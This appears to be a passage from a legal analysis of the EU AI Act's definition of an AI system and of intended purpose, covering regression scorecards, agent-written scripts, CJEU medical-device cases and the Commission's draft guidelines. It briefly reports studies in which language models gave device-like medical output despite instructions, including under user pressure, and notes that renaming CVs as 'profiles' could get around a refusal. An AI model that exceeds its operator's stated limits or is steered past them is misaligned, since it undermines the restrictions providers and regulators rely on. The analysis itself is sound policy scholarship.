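In *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), the European Banking Federation (EBF) and six other finance associations called traditional credit scoring "rule-based" and asked lawmakers to say that regression raises concerns only when combined with machine learning. The final recital does not include that wording. Later that year, the Commission singled out logistic regression as a source of questions in its public consultation, according to the response by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices* (2024).

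*Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents and ordinary citizens 5.74%. A major worry among respondents was that the definition might cover traditional software. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression then delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading.

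The resulting passage, paragraph 42, is badly written. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and it gives linear and logistic regression as examples. The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it suggests that many years of established use may indicate this.

Lenders read the passage as excluding regression itself. Villalobos-Quesada thinks it probably excludes only software that helps compute a regression. On that reading, the Act does not cover a program that finds the weights faster, but it may cover the credit model that uses them.

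The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, also takes the narrower view of the exclusion. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argues that regression is within scope when it helps to make decisions about people, such as whether somebody qualifies for public assistance, because the model then shapes a decision and does not merely speed up a calculation. ICCL also finds a contradiction, since under Recital 12 the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model with that capacity cannot be basic data processing. It adds that a method's age should be irrelevant and objects to excluding systems because of their performance.

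ICCL has the stronger argument about the text. Regression takes its weights from data, so its rules aren't defined solely by people, and nothing in Article 3(1) exempts old methods. But a model isn't AI just because it is used to make decisions about people, since a hand-written rule can be used that way too.

The case for exempting regression is stronger as policy than as a reading of the legal definition. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for German banks and insurers, argues that people choose the structure of these models and that anyone can trace how each factor affects the result. Lenders already validate and monitor them under financial rules. A second set of duties would cost money and draw supervisors away from riskier systems. These are reasons for lighter duties, but they don't show that regression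 does not infer. A bank can also wrongly reject applicants using a scorecard it fully understands.

The German Banking Industry Committee accepts that regression can form part of an AI system. It would count the whole system as AI if other components materially shape the decision logic, for example by generating the factors that the regression uses.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, offer a more exact way to describe such combinations. They grade systems by how much the data determine:

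| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | hand-written rules |
| 1 | the numbers in a formula that people chose | logistic regression |
| 2 | which of several prepared options to use | automatic selection of factors |
| 3 | the structure of the rules | a decision tree |
| 4 | the features in which the system represents its input | a language model |

They regard Level 0 as outside the Act and Levels 3 and 4 as inside, and leave Levels 1 and 2 open. To test the scale, they built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. An algorithm divided incomes and other values into bands and selected the factors for the first scorecard, while people did both by hand for the second. Both scorecards ended with a logistic regression, but the automated banding put the first at Level 3, while the second was at Level 1.

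The scorecards performed almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard would rank the defaulter as riskier about 85.2% of the time, and the manual one about 85.0%. The automated scorecard gave borrowers 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late, −13 for one and −28 for two or more, while the manual one gave 8, −14 and −29. A lender could therefore move a scorecard from clearly covered by the legal definition to disputed by having an analyst set the bands, and few applicants would notice.

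Medical software has the same problem. Villalobos-Quesada applied the seven elements to SPIDeRR, a tool that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from a patient's answers to a questionnaire. Researchers chose its variables, training set the weights, and a person could do the final calculation by hand. Villalobos-Quesada could not settle whether it is an AI system, partly because a user has to start each calculation. The Commission requires so little autonomy that this probably doesn't matter, but it remains unclear whether the tool performs inference. The question doesn't arise under medical device law, which applies based on the tool's medical purpose, whatever the technique.

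A lender that relies on paragraph 42 takes a risk, because the guidelines are not binding and even the industry wants them clarified. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee reported signs that the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering its position and could extend the definition to common statistical methods.

### Cases before the EU courts

No EU court appears to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two references from Bulgaria as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Smith doubts that either can succeed on that basis yet.

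The first, C-806/24, began when a mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic billing was automated decision-making under the Act. The Sofia District Court sent 17 questions, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), but none is about the definition of an AI system. A question about the definition would have been useful, because if the billing software only applies a tariff that people wrote, it is basic data processing, and the Act gives the customer no right to an explanation.

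The Sofia court sent another reference in the same dispute, but the Court of Justice dismissed it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), cites a lack of sufficient information.

C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers involving an expert's report, bears more directly on the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) says the expert's software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether the high-risk category covers a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The "or" treats automation and AI as interchangeable, but Article 3(1) does not. A simulator that only solves equations of motion might not infer anything in the Act's sense.

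The Court of Justice could still answer without defining AI. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points out that the relevant part of Annex III covers systems for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and that a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority. On a literal reading, the software would fall outside the high-risk category whether or not it is AI.

### Agents with a language model in the loop

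An agent infers if a language model chooses its next step. The Commission cites models that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) as an example of machine learning. Poretschkin and Naeven place language models at their highest level. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a definition of a model as the component an AI system uses to make inferences from inputs.

Nannini and colleagues find that an agent also meets the remaining elements. The reference to "varying levels" of autonomy covers agents that need confirmation for every action as well as those that need none. An agent's memory can count as adaptiveness, and its tools let it influence its environment.

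A provider can't avoid the definition by arguing that most of its product is ordinary code. People wrote the loop, the permissions and the list of tools, and the model may account for only a few lines that call another company's service, but the recital excludes only systems whose rules come *solely* from people. Poretschkin and Naeven likewise grade a whole workflow by its highest-level component. In a recruitment agent, a single call to a model that ranks the candidates is enough for the whole agent to qualify. *Mind The Gap* (2026) explains that the loop generates new, unprogrammed paths to an objective, so the people who wrote the loop did not write the steps that the agent takes.

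### Fixed workflows and models that only format text

Some companies sell products as "agents" that contain no model. One such program might approve an invoice if it matches a purchase order and is below €500, and otherwise send it to a manager. People wrote both rules and fixed their order, so the program is basic data processing even though it is sold as an agent.

The answer is less certain if the product has a large set of human-written rules and an engine that combines them. The German Banking Industry Committee says that classical expert systems in health insurance are outside the definition because they always give the same result under predefined rules. The Commission's example of a medical expert system suggests the opposite, so such a product may be covered by the Act even if it contains no machine learning.

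Adding a language model to a fixed workflow "only to format text" may or may not make the whole workflow an AI system. A hiring program might reject applicants with less than six years' experience under a rule the employer wrote, then use a language model to turn the result into a polite email. The email writer is an AI system because it generates content, but it had no part in the rejection. If the employer can really separate the email writer from the rule, it has a good argument that the rejecting program is not an AI system.

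Now suppose the model comes first and turns each CV into a table of dates and job titles. One applicant writes "at Keller since 2019, part-time from 2021". The model has to enter a number of years, and it might count part-time work in full or by half. With a cut-off at six years, that choice can decide whether the program rejects the applicant. The model supplies the fact on which the rule depends, so the program as a whole infers its output, although the provider may call this step formatting. The program would probably count as an AI system even under the German Banking Industry Committee's narrower test of whether a component materially shapes the decision logic.

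The importance of the model's contribution is not part of the Article 3(1) test. It matters under the Article 6(3) filter, which applies only after the provider has accepted that it has an AI system.

### Scripts that an agent leaves behind

Suppose a lender gives a coding agent ten years of loan records and asks for a program that sorts new applications. The agent analyses the records, picks the factors and cut-offs that best separate good loans from bad ones, and writes 200 lines of if-then rules. The lender runs this script every day and never uses the agent again. The same application always gets the same answer, and anyone who can read code can see why. The lender says the script is a rule-based system and therefore outside the Act.

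Recital 12, however, excludes rule-based systems only if their rules are "defined solely by natural persons", and people did not define these. The lender can't rely on the exclusion for basic data processing either. The Commission reserves that for software with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle, and the agent modelled the loan records while building the script.

The script must still meet the definition of an AI system. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as describing the building phase, and the recital refers to deriving "models or algorithms" from data. The agent derived an algorithm from the loan records. The result closely resembles a decision tree, which a learning algorithm builds from data. A decision tree also runs as fixed if-then rules once built, and Poretschkin and Naeven treat decision trees as capable of inference. It would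 be strange if a lender could take a decision tree outside the Act by having a language model write it.

The lender's best reply is that the agent, not the script, has the capability to infer. A bridge designed with AI, for example, is not itself an AI system. But this argument would also exempt decision trees, because a finished tree doesn't contain the algorithm that built it either.

The wording can also be read too broadly. If one rule from a model were enough to make software an AI system, payroll software would qualify when a coding assistant supplied a rounding rule. A more sensible test is who chose the rules that determine the output. People defined the rules if a credit officer specifies every factor and cut-off and the agent only translates them into code, but not if the agent chose the factors and cut-offs from data.

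In an intermediate case, the lender asks for "a sensible scoring script" but supplies no records, so the agent draws the weights from whatever its model learned in training. People still did not define the rules, but it is less clear that the agent derived them from "inputs or data" in the recital's sense. Applicants may be worse off than with the first script, because nobody has checked these weights against actual loans.

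Human review can change whether a system counts as inferring, but only if it changes the rules. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, a system still infers if an expert merges two similar bands that an algorithm produced for a scorecard, because the structure derived from data remains. Replacing the bands with the expert's own removes that inference. By the same reasoning, a credit officer who reads and approves all 200 lines has not defined the rules, but would do so by replacing the cut-offs throughout with the bank's own.

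The finished script won't show whether a person or a model chose each rule. A lender that wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore keep its instructions to the agent, the data, the first draft and the later edits.

Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, warn that excluding rule-based systems invites regulatory arbitrage when their rules include results from statistics or machine learning. Agents make this much easier, because a company can ask one to turn a model's behaviour into a script in an afternoon. The Commission's guidelines do not mention agent-written scripts, and a provider could reasonably argue that they are excluded until the Commission or a court addresses them. But the wording favours including a script if a model chose the script's decision rules from data.

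### Definitions by technique, capability or risk

Lawmakers can define AI by its techniques, its capabilities or the risks they want to reduce. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act listed techniques, including machine learning, general statistical methods and optimisation. As Poretschkin and Naeven report, critics objected mainly that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. Some also doubted that lawmakers could update it fast enough. The final Act relies instead on a capability, inference, which should go out of date more slowly but is harder to apply.

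In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, Schuett (2023) argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. A good legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and people should be able to understand and apply it. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. The alternative is to start from a particular risk and define its main sources, such as facial recognition or a system's ability to act physically on its surroundings.

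Casey and Lemley (2020) reach a similar conclusion about robots in *You Might Be a Robot*. They doubt that a right definition exists, because the technology changes quickly and the line between robots, people and simple machines is unclear. They would prefer laws to regulate conduct where possible, whoever or whatever carries it out. For example, a rule against unfairly rejecting loan applicants would apply equally to a clerk, a scorecard and an AI agent.

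The AI Act partly follows this advice, because its definition only decides which systems are then assessed for risk. Covering too much is therefore usually a smaller error than covering too little. Most of the extra systems would face no duties anyway, as the Commission emphasises, whereas a definition that is too narrow lets a system with serious effects escape the whole Act. Covering too much is a problem mainly for listed uses such as credit scoring, where simple methods are common, but lawmakers listed those uses because they can seriously harm people.

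The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, thinks that whether a system meets the definition of AI makes little practical difference outside the uses the Act regulates. Within those uses, it expects the sophisticated technology to be clearly AI in many cases, which is probably true of agents but not of scorecards. Data Protection Report suggests first asking whether the Act regulates the use, and analysing the definition only if it does.

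Meinel and colleagues would identify AI systems by "limited controllability" rather than technical complexity. They use COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes, to show that fairly simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. Their test seems to suit agents well, since an agent may take steps that nobody planned. It might fit the lender's script less well, because people can easily read, edit and switch off the script even though its rules came from a model.

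Two sets of rules in North America do not test for inference. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and names rule-based systems and regression among the techniques. California's employment regulations on automated-decision systems, in force since October 2025, cover computational processes that make decisions about jobs or help people make them, whether the processes use AI, statistics or other data processing.

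California's regulations would cover an employer that used a script written by an agent to rank job applicants, whoever chose the cut-offs. They also cover a simple hand-written rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence, which the AI Act deliberately excludes. Californian regulators can accept that breadth more easily because their rules concern discrimination, which an employer must avoid whatever method it uses, while the AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to set up extensive documentation, testing and oversight.

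## Establishing the intended purpose

Once a provider accepts that its agent is an AI system, the intended purpose decides whether the agent can be high-risk. An authority determines that purpose from the manual, website, sales slides and contract, so it doesn't have to find out what the company's managers were thinking. The company wrote all of these documents, often with help from a lawyer who knew the legal definition.

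### What counts as evidence of purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in the intended purpose, and the provider's own documents and statements are the evidence for it. The European Commission quotes this definition in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. EU medical device law has a very similar definition. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) divides that definition into two formal conditions. The information must come from the manufacturer, and it must appear in one of the places the regulation lists.

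The American rule on "intended uses" of medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, is broader. It concerns the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for labelling the product. The FDA can show that intent from the company's claims, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

| | AI Act, Article 3(12) | EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 2(12) | US, 21 CFR 801.4 |
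|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | the provider's | the manufacturer's | that of whoever is responsible for the labelling |
| Evidence | instructions, sales materials and statements, technical documentation | label, instructions, sales materials and statements, clinical evaluation | claims, advertising, statements, design, circumstances of distribution |
| The company's knowledge of how people use the product | not listed | not listed | can count, with an exception |

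Suppose the maker of an office agent learns from its usage data that hundreds of clinics use the agent to work out drug doses. The FDA could cite that knowledge as evidence of an intended use. The exception, which stops the FDA from inferring a new intended use solely because the maker knows that doctors have found one, protects makers of medical devices already lawfully on sale. An EU authority would have to look for a statement by the maker, and might not find one.

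The AI Act's list of evidence for a system's intended purpose includes technical documentation, which can reveal more than a brochure. If a test report shows that a provider tested its agent on ranking CVs, this suggests the provider expected customers to use it for that. But the Act requires full technical documentation only for high-risk systems, so a provider that considers its agent low-risk may never write the documentation that would show it is high-risk.

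Lawmakers have good reasons to start from the maker's own statements. A company needs to know its duties before it sells anything, and it can't control every buyer. A test based on what a product *can* do would classify spreadsheets as medical devices and credit-scoring systems.

The drawback of relying on intended purpose is that a company can honestly describe the same product in two ways. It might say that its software "ranks applicants by their fit for the job", or that it "sorts documents by similarity to a reference text". Only the first describes a use listed in Annex III. The more expensive the high-risk duties are to meet, the more attractive the vaguer description becomes. Medical device makers have had the same incentive for decades, and the courts have partly sided with them.

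### A brain-signal recorder with no medical purpose

The Dutch company BioSemi made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment, as the company stated on its website.

A competitor, Brain Products, sued in Germany, arguing that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device whatever its intended use (Building Better Healthcare, *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*). Brain Products lost twice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then had doubts and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

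Its argument had some support in the medical device directive then in force, which listed four purposes that made a product a device. Two mentioned a disease, an injury or a handicap, but another was simply the "investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a physiological process". Recording brain signals investigates a physiological process. But so does a jogger's heart-rate monitor, and hardly anyone thought those monitors needed certification as medical devices.

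In November 2012 the Court of Justice ruled for BioSemi in *Brain Products*, C-219/11, holding that a product can fit the words of the definition and still fall outside the directive if its manufacturer doesn't intend it for a medical purpose.

An agent's provider could correctly cite this case to argue that capability alone does not establish an intended purpose, but not to argue that a sentence on a website is enough to rule one out. BioSemi's statement matched its product's actual market, which was research, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a company disclaims medical use and then markets the product to hospitals.

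### Prescribing software and the use of patient data

In *Snitem*, the 2017 case on French prescribing software, the Court of Justice repeated the rule from *Brain Products* that use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a device (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, 2017). The manufacturer must intend the software for a specifically medical purpose. The court then inferred that purpose from what the software did with patients' data.

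| Outside the definition | Inside the definition |
|---|---|
| stores, collects or transmits patient data | compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering |
| gives the generic name of a drug the doctor plans to prescribe | warns of a drug interaction for this patient |
| shows the contraindications from the drug maker's leaflet | detects a contraindication or an excessive dose for this patient |

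The French court had asked whether it mattered that the software never acts on anyone's body. The Court of Justice said no, because lawmakers had focused on the software's purpose, not on how it produces its effects. It also cited Commission guidance that, to count as a device, software must create or modify medical information about a particular patient, for example by calculation or comparison. Storage, lossless compression and simple search do not qualify.

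An agent can go from giving general drug information to giving patient-specific warnings just because a hospital gives it access to a database, with no change to its software or marketing. If a doctor asks a general agent about ibuprofen, the agent might list the drug's interactions, as a digital library would. If the scaffolding has already put the patient's record into the model's input, the same question may produce a warning that this patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner that is risky to combine with ibuprofen.

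*Snitem* therefore makes it hard to disguise the purpose of a dedicated product. A company can call its dose checker "information support", but the comparison with patient data shows what the product is for. The judgment is less useful for a product that makes such comparisons only when somebody asks.

### Blank wristbands and exaggerated marketing

The Court of Justice returned to the subject on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach*, C-427/24, a case about plastic wristbands for identifying patients. Zebra Technologies made them, and the distributor Diagramm Halbach sold them unprinted to a German nursing service. Zebra claimed in its promotional material that good wristbands help staff check the "five rights" of medication: the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. It also quoted statistics on medical errors. A German association against unfair competition argued that this made the wristbands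 medical devices, so the distributor should have checked for a CE mark.

The court disagreed. As Osborne Clarke explains, only statements about the product's use are decisive, and Zebra had described that use as identifying patients. The error statistics were context meant to promote sales. The wristbands also had no medical function, since a nameplate would identify the patient just as well. A product is a medical device only if the manufacturer's statements about its use give it a medical purpose and it is objectively able to serve that purpose.

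Osborne Clarke adds that a maker can't take a product outside device law by deleting medical language. A maker that deleted every medical statement would appear to fail the first of the test's two conditions, but it probably can't delete them all, because it still has to tell buyers what the product does. "Warns when a dose is too high for this patient's kidneys" describes a medical use without the word "medical". Deleting medical language works much better for a product, such as a general agent, with so many uses that its maker can describe it without mentioning any of them.

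Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the ruling to AI tools. Software that transcribes a consultation, drafts a referral letter or fills in a record may be administrative. Software is more likely to be a device if it ranks possible diagnoses, predicts that a patient will get worse or suggests a dose. The law firm advises companies to assess each feature separately, because one platform can contain both kinds.

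Sidley also notes that the possibility of printing on the wristbands later did not affect their classification when the distributor supplied them. The ruling helps the provider of a general agent argue that authorities should judge its product as supplied, since it too supplies a blank product that customers configure. It doesn't help the provider argue that the product lacks a medical function, because an agent that receives a diagnosis can recommend a treatment, while a wristband with a diagnosis printed on it only displays it.

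### Wellness, diagnosis and the WHOOP dispute

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device rules against low-risk general wellness products. An app that tracks how long someone sleeps is a wellness product, but one that detects sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, is a device.

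WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep, exertion and recovery. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure once a day. WHOOP called this a wellness feature and said it was not for diagnosis. The FDA rejected that description in a July 2025 warning letter. It argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the disclaimer did not change the intended use. It also considered the feature too risky for the wellness policy, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure might rely on a falsely normal reading.

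WHOOP replied that the FDA was overstepping its authority, and it kept offering the feature. It pointed out that the feature gave only a daily estimated range and midpoint, unlike the cuffs that doctors use. It also compared blood pressure with breathing rate and heart-rate variability, which doctors use but wellness products already report.

WHOOP had a fair point about consistency. If a number becomes medical because doctors use it in diagnosis, very few body measurements are left for wellness products. But the FDA was right that a disclaimer can't control how people understand a number. Most people who see 150/95 will think of high blood pressure whether or not the app mentions it.

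In January 2026, the FDA revised its general wellness guidance and moved towards WHOOP's position. A non-invasive wearable may now estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker does not offer it for diagnosing or managing disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device. The product also must not prompt specific medical action, and values that resemble clinical readings need validation. The agency had changed its view of when the same measurement implies a medical purpose, although Congress had not changed the statute in those six months.

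These conditions are easier to meet with a fixed display, because the maker can check every message before release, than with an agent that reads the data. A user could connect a wellness band to a general assistant and ask, "My pressure is up again, should I take a second tablet?" Any direct answer would be advice on managing a disease. Yet the band's maker has kept to the wellness conditions, and the assistant's maker may never have mentioned blood pressure.

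### The Commission's draft rule for general-purpose systems

In paragraphs 10 to 13 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to stop providers from benefiting from vagueness. Paragraph 10 distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition outside it. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously, including each context if there are several.

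Paragraph 12 contains the rule that matters most for general agents. If a provider's materials present a system as "broadly applicable" across tasks and settings, without consistently restricting how customers may use it or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include high-risk uses. This makes the system high-risk. The rule applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning "effectively provides for or promotes such uses". Under paragraph 13, providers make the assessment themselves and national authorities supervise it.

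For an office agent that can rank job applicants, the results would probably be these:

| Terms of service | Other materials | Is hiring part of the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| silent on hiring | "for every task in your company" | yes |
| exclude hiring | a video in which the agent shortlists candidates | yes, because the disclaimer fails |
| exclude hiring | "for every task in your company", with no hiring examples | unclear |
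| exclude hiring | the same exclusion in the manual and sales materials; examples about invoices and meetings | no |
| silent on hiring | sold only for summarising meetings | no |

The unclear case may well be the most common. The slogan doesn't promote hiring specifically, so the provider can say that the rule on failed disclaimers doesn't apply. But the Commission also wants limits to be described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. "Every task" contradicts an exclusion, so a cautious provider would change the slogan.

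Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity" and read it as meaning that a disclaimer fails once the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft is slightly more lenient, because a disclaimer fails only if the provider's presentation of the system provides for those uses or promotes them. If a provider acknowledges in a technical manual that the agent could rank CVs, but tells customers not to use it that way, the exclusion should still apply.

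The draft also doesn't go as far as the American rule. An authority may compare everything the provider has published, but paragraph 12 does not make customers' actual behaviour evidence of purpose. That behaviour probably matters indirectly, because a provider whose own data show thousands of recruiters using its system to rank applicants can't easily argue that this use was unforeseeable.

### Would most general assistants become high-risk?

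BSA, the trade association for business software companies, objects strongly to paragraph 12 in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), arguing that the paragraph classifies systems by what they can do instead of what they are intended for. A general-purpose system can serve almost any use, and no provider can technically prevent all the high-risk ones. On BSA's reading, nearly every general assistant would be high-risk, and the Act's separate treatment of general-purpose AI would mean little.

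The draft itself gives this some support. In paragraph 10 the Commission says that foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose, but in paragraph 12 it treats foreseeability as a factor in bringing uses within that purpose. The Act also gives some support, because it defines purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that says nothing about hiring has arguably not specified it.

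But BSA leaves out half of the test, under which feasibility matters only if the provider has presented the system as broadly applicable and has not consistently excluded high-risk uses. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Act's Advisory Forum, calls the industry's reading a strawman for this reason. He or she adds that providers already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can exclude other uses too.

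That comparison is weak because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable, while a request to rank CVs is hard to distinguish from other text comparison. A model that refused to rank CVs might also refuse to compare suppliers' bids, and a user could get around the refusal by calling the CVs "profiles". Both sides are arguing about technical barriers, but the Commission's wording is mostly about documents. A provider that coherently excludes hiring in everything it publishes seems to satisfy paragraph 12 even if its model would still rank CVs when asked.

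BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. This would not achieve much, since under the preceding sentence high-risk uses would still count as included whenever a broadly marketed system does not exclude them. BSA's earlier submission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), makes the more useful request for examples of contract terms and use policies that are sufficient to limit high-risk uses. Providers can't meet the "consistently" requirement unless they know how much consistency the Commission expects.

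The same submission proposes that a system should stay out of the high-risk category if its provider says it was not *specifically designed* for high-risk uses. This test would be far too easy to pass, because a general assistant is not specifically designed for any particular use. Its provider could truthfully say so while encouraging recruiters to buy it.

Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider", but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) takes the view that the user sets the purpose of a general tool. BSA similarly says that a customer who puts a general system to a high-risk use has changed its purpose and should be responsible. A deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, but a use changes the purpose only if the original purpose didn't already include it. Paragraph 12 settles what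 the original purpose included. DLA Piper itself accepts that the paragraph effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that rebutting it may be difficult.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, expects some general-purpose models to become high-risk in deployment even though their providers never intended it. The organisation wants the guidelines to state when the deployer becomes responsible in such cases.

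Paragraph 12, if the Commission keeps it, may mainly affect marketing. A general assistant that excluded no uses would be high-risk for hiring, credit, education and border control, and few companies would accept that when they could write a few paragraphs of exclusions instead. Companies would probably remove the recruitment examples from their websites and perhaps sell a separate, compliant product for hiring. Employers who kept using the general assistant to rank applicants would then be breaking its terms, but applicants would be no better protected unless somebody enforced the employers' own duties.

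Existing terms would need rewriting to have this effect. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit *without human review*. An employer may therefore use the model to rank applicants if a recruiter reviews the ranking. Annex III covers systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates, with no general exception for those whose results a recruiter reviews, so a policy like this restricts a high-risk use without excluding it.

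Paragraph 12 could still change before the guidelines are final. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future advice.

### What models do despite instructions and disclaimers

A written exclusion is more convincing if the product stays within it. Two studies of medical answers suggest that language models often exceed such limits unless their developers make a particular effort to enforce them.

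In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the criteria for the US exemption for clinical decision support and told them to stay within it. In preventive care scenarios, every answer did. In time-critical emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's resembled the output of a medical device, for instance by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction.

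The researchers also had a user pose as a desperate trainee doctor who needed direct answers. Between 36% and 80% of responses were device-like, depending on the model and the prompt. A provider should therefore not assume that an instruction such as "do not give medical advice" works, especially when a user pushes for an answer.

A bystander at a cardiac arrest needs to hear "call an ambulance and start chest compressions", and the patient could die if the answer is limited to stay within an exemption. It would therefore be unfair to fault the models for answering. The study shows a conflict between the helpful answer and the legal category, but not that the developers of GPT-4 or Llama-3 intended a medical use.

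In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs). They counted the answers that included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor.

| | Earliest models tested | Models from 2025 |
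|---|---|---|
| Answers to health questions with a disclaimer | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Interpretations of medical images with a disclaimer | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The fall in warnings from 26% to 1% of answers by 2025 matters for proving purpose because providers often cite such warnings as a sign that their product is for information only. The warning may have remained in the terms of service or in small print under the chat window. However, people stop reading disclaimers that appear in every answer, and a warning attached to "how many bones are in the hand?" protects nobody. An authority can therefore learn little from the fall about whether the answers became more dangerous.

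Neither study covers the models on sale in late 2026, so the percentages are not current rates. Developers' statements about newer models suggest that these models give more individual health advice. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) scored models on 5,000 realistic health conversations using criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%, while the older GPT-4o scored 32%. Later that year OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions. A company that advertises better health answers will find it harder to claim that health is an unintended use of its product.

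### Health assistants and their terms

Some companies now offer health features openly. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which let users connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI suggested using the product to understand test results and prepare for appointments, but said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That month, Anthropic announced similar connections to health records for Claude subscribers in the United States.

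The medical cases suggest how regulators might treat the disclaimer. Storing a blood test or explaining what potassium is resembles the software that *Snitem* left outside device law. Telling users that their potassium is high *because of the tablets in their record* compares a patient's data with medical knowledge, and the French prescribing software was a device because it did the same. A company that invites people to connect their records and ask about their results is itself describing this second use, whatever its disclaimer says about diagnosis.

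OpenAI can reasonably reply that people have always looked up their test results, that the doctor still makes the diagnosis, and that patients who understand their numbers ask better questions. *Diagramm Halbach* also allows a product to be useful in health care without being a medical device. This argument holds when the assistant offers explanations or questions to ask a doctor, but it is weaker when the assistant tells someone that a symptom can wait until Monday. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch, so EU authorities did not immediately have to decide whether it was a medical device.

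### Where a general agent's purpose comes from

A general agent may have no definite use until someone gives it a task, tools and a prompt. *Mind The Gap* argues that the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose is a foundational flaw, because the developer can't foresee an agent's steps.

That criticism confuses an agent's steps with its use. The Act requires the provider to specify the use, not every action. The provider of a recruitment agent can't predict which databases the agent will search, but it knows that the agent is for recruiting people. The criticism is stronger for an agent sold for no particular job, because the provider doesn't know the use either.

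The user's instruction is the clearest sign of what an agent is doing at a given moment, but it has the least legal weight. A manager who asks a general office agent for the five best job candidates sets an objective, but the intended purpose is still whatever the provider's materials say it is. If the provider had sold the agent for every task and excluded nothing, hiring would already be part of that purpose under paragraph 12, and the manager's request would be an ordinary use of a high-risk system.

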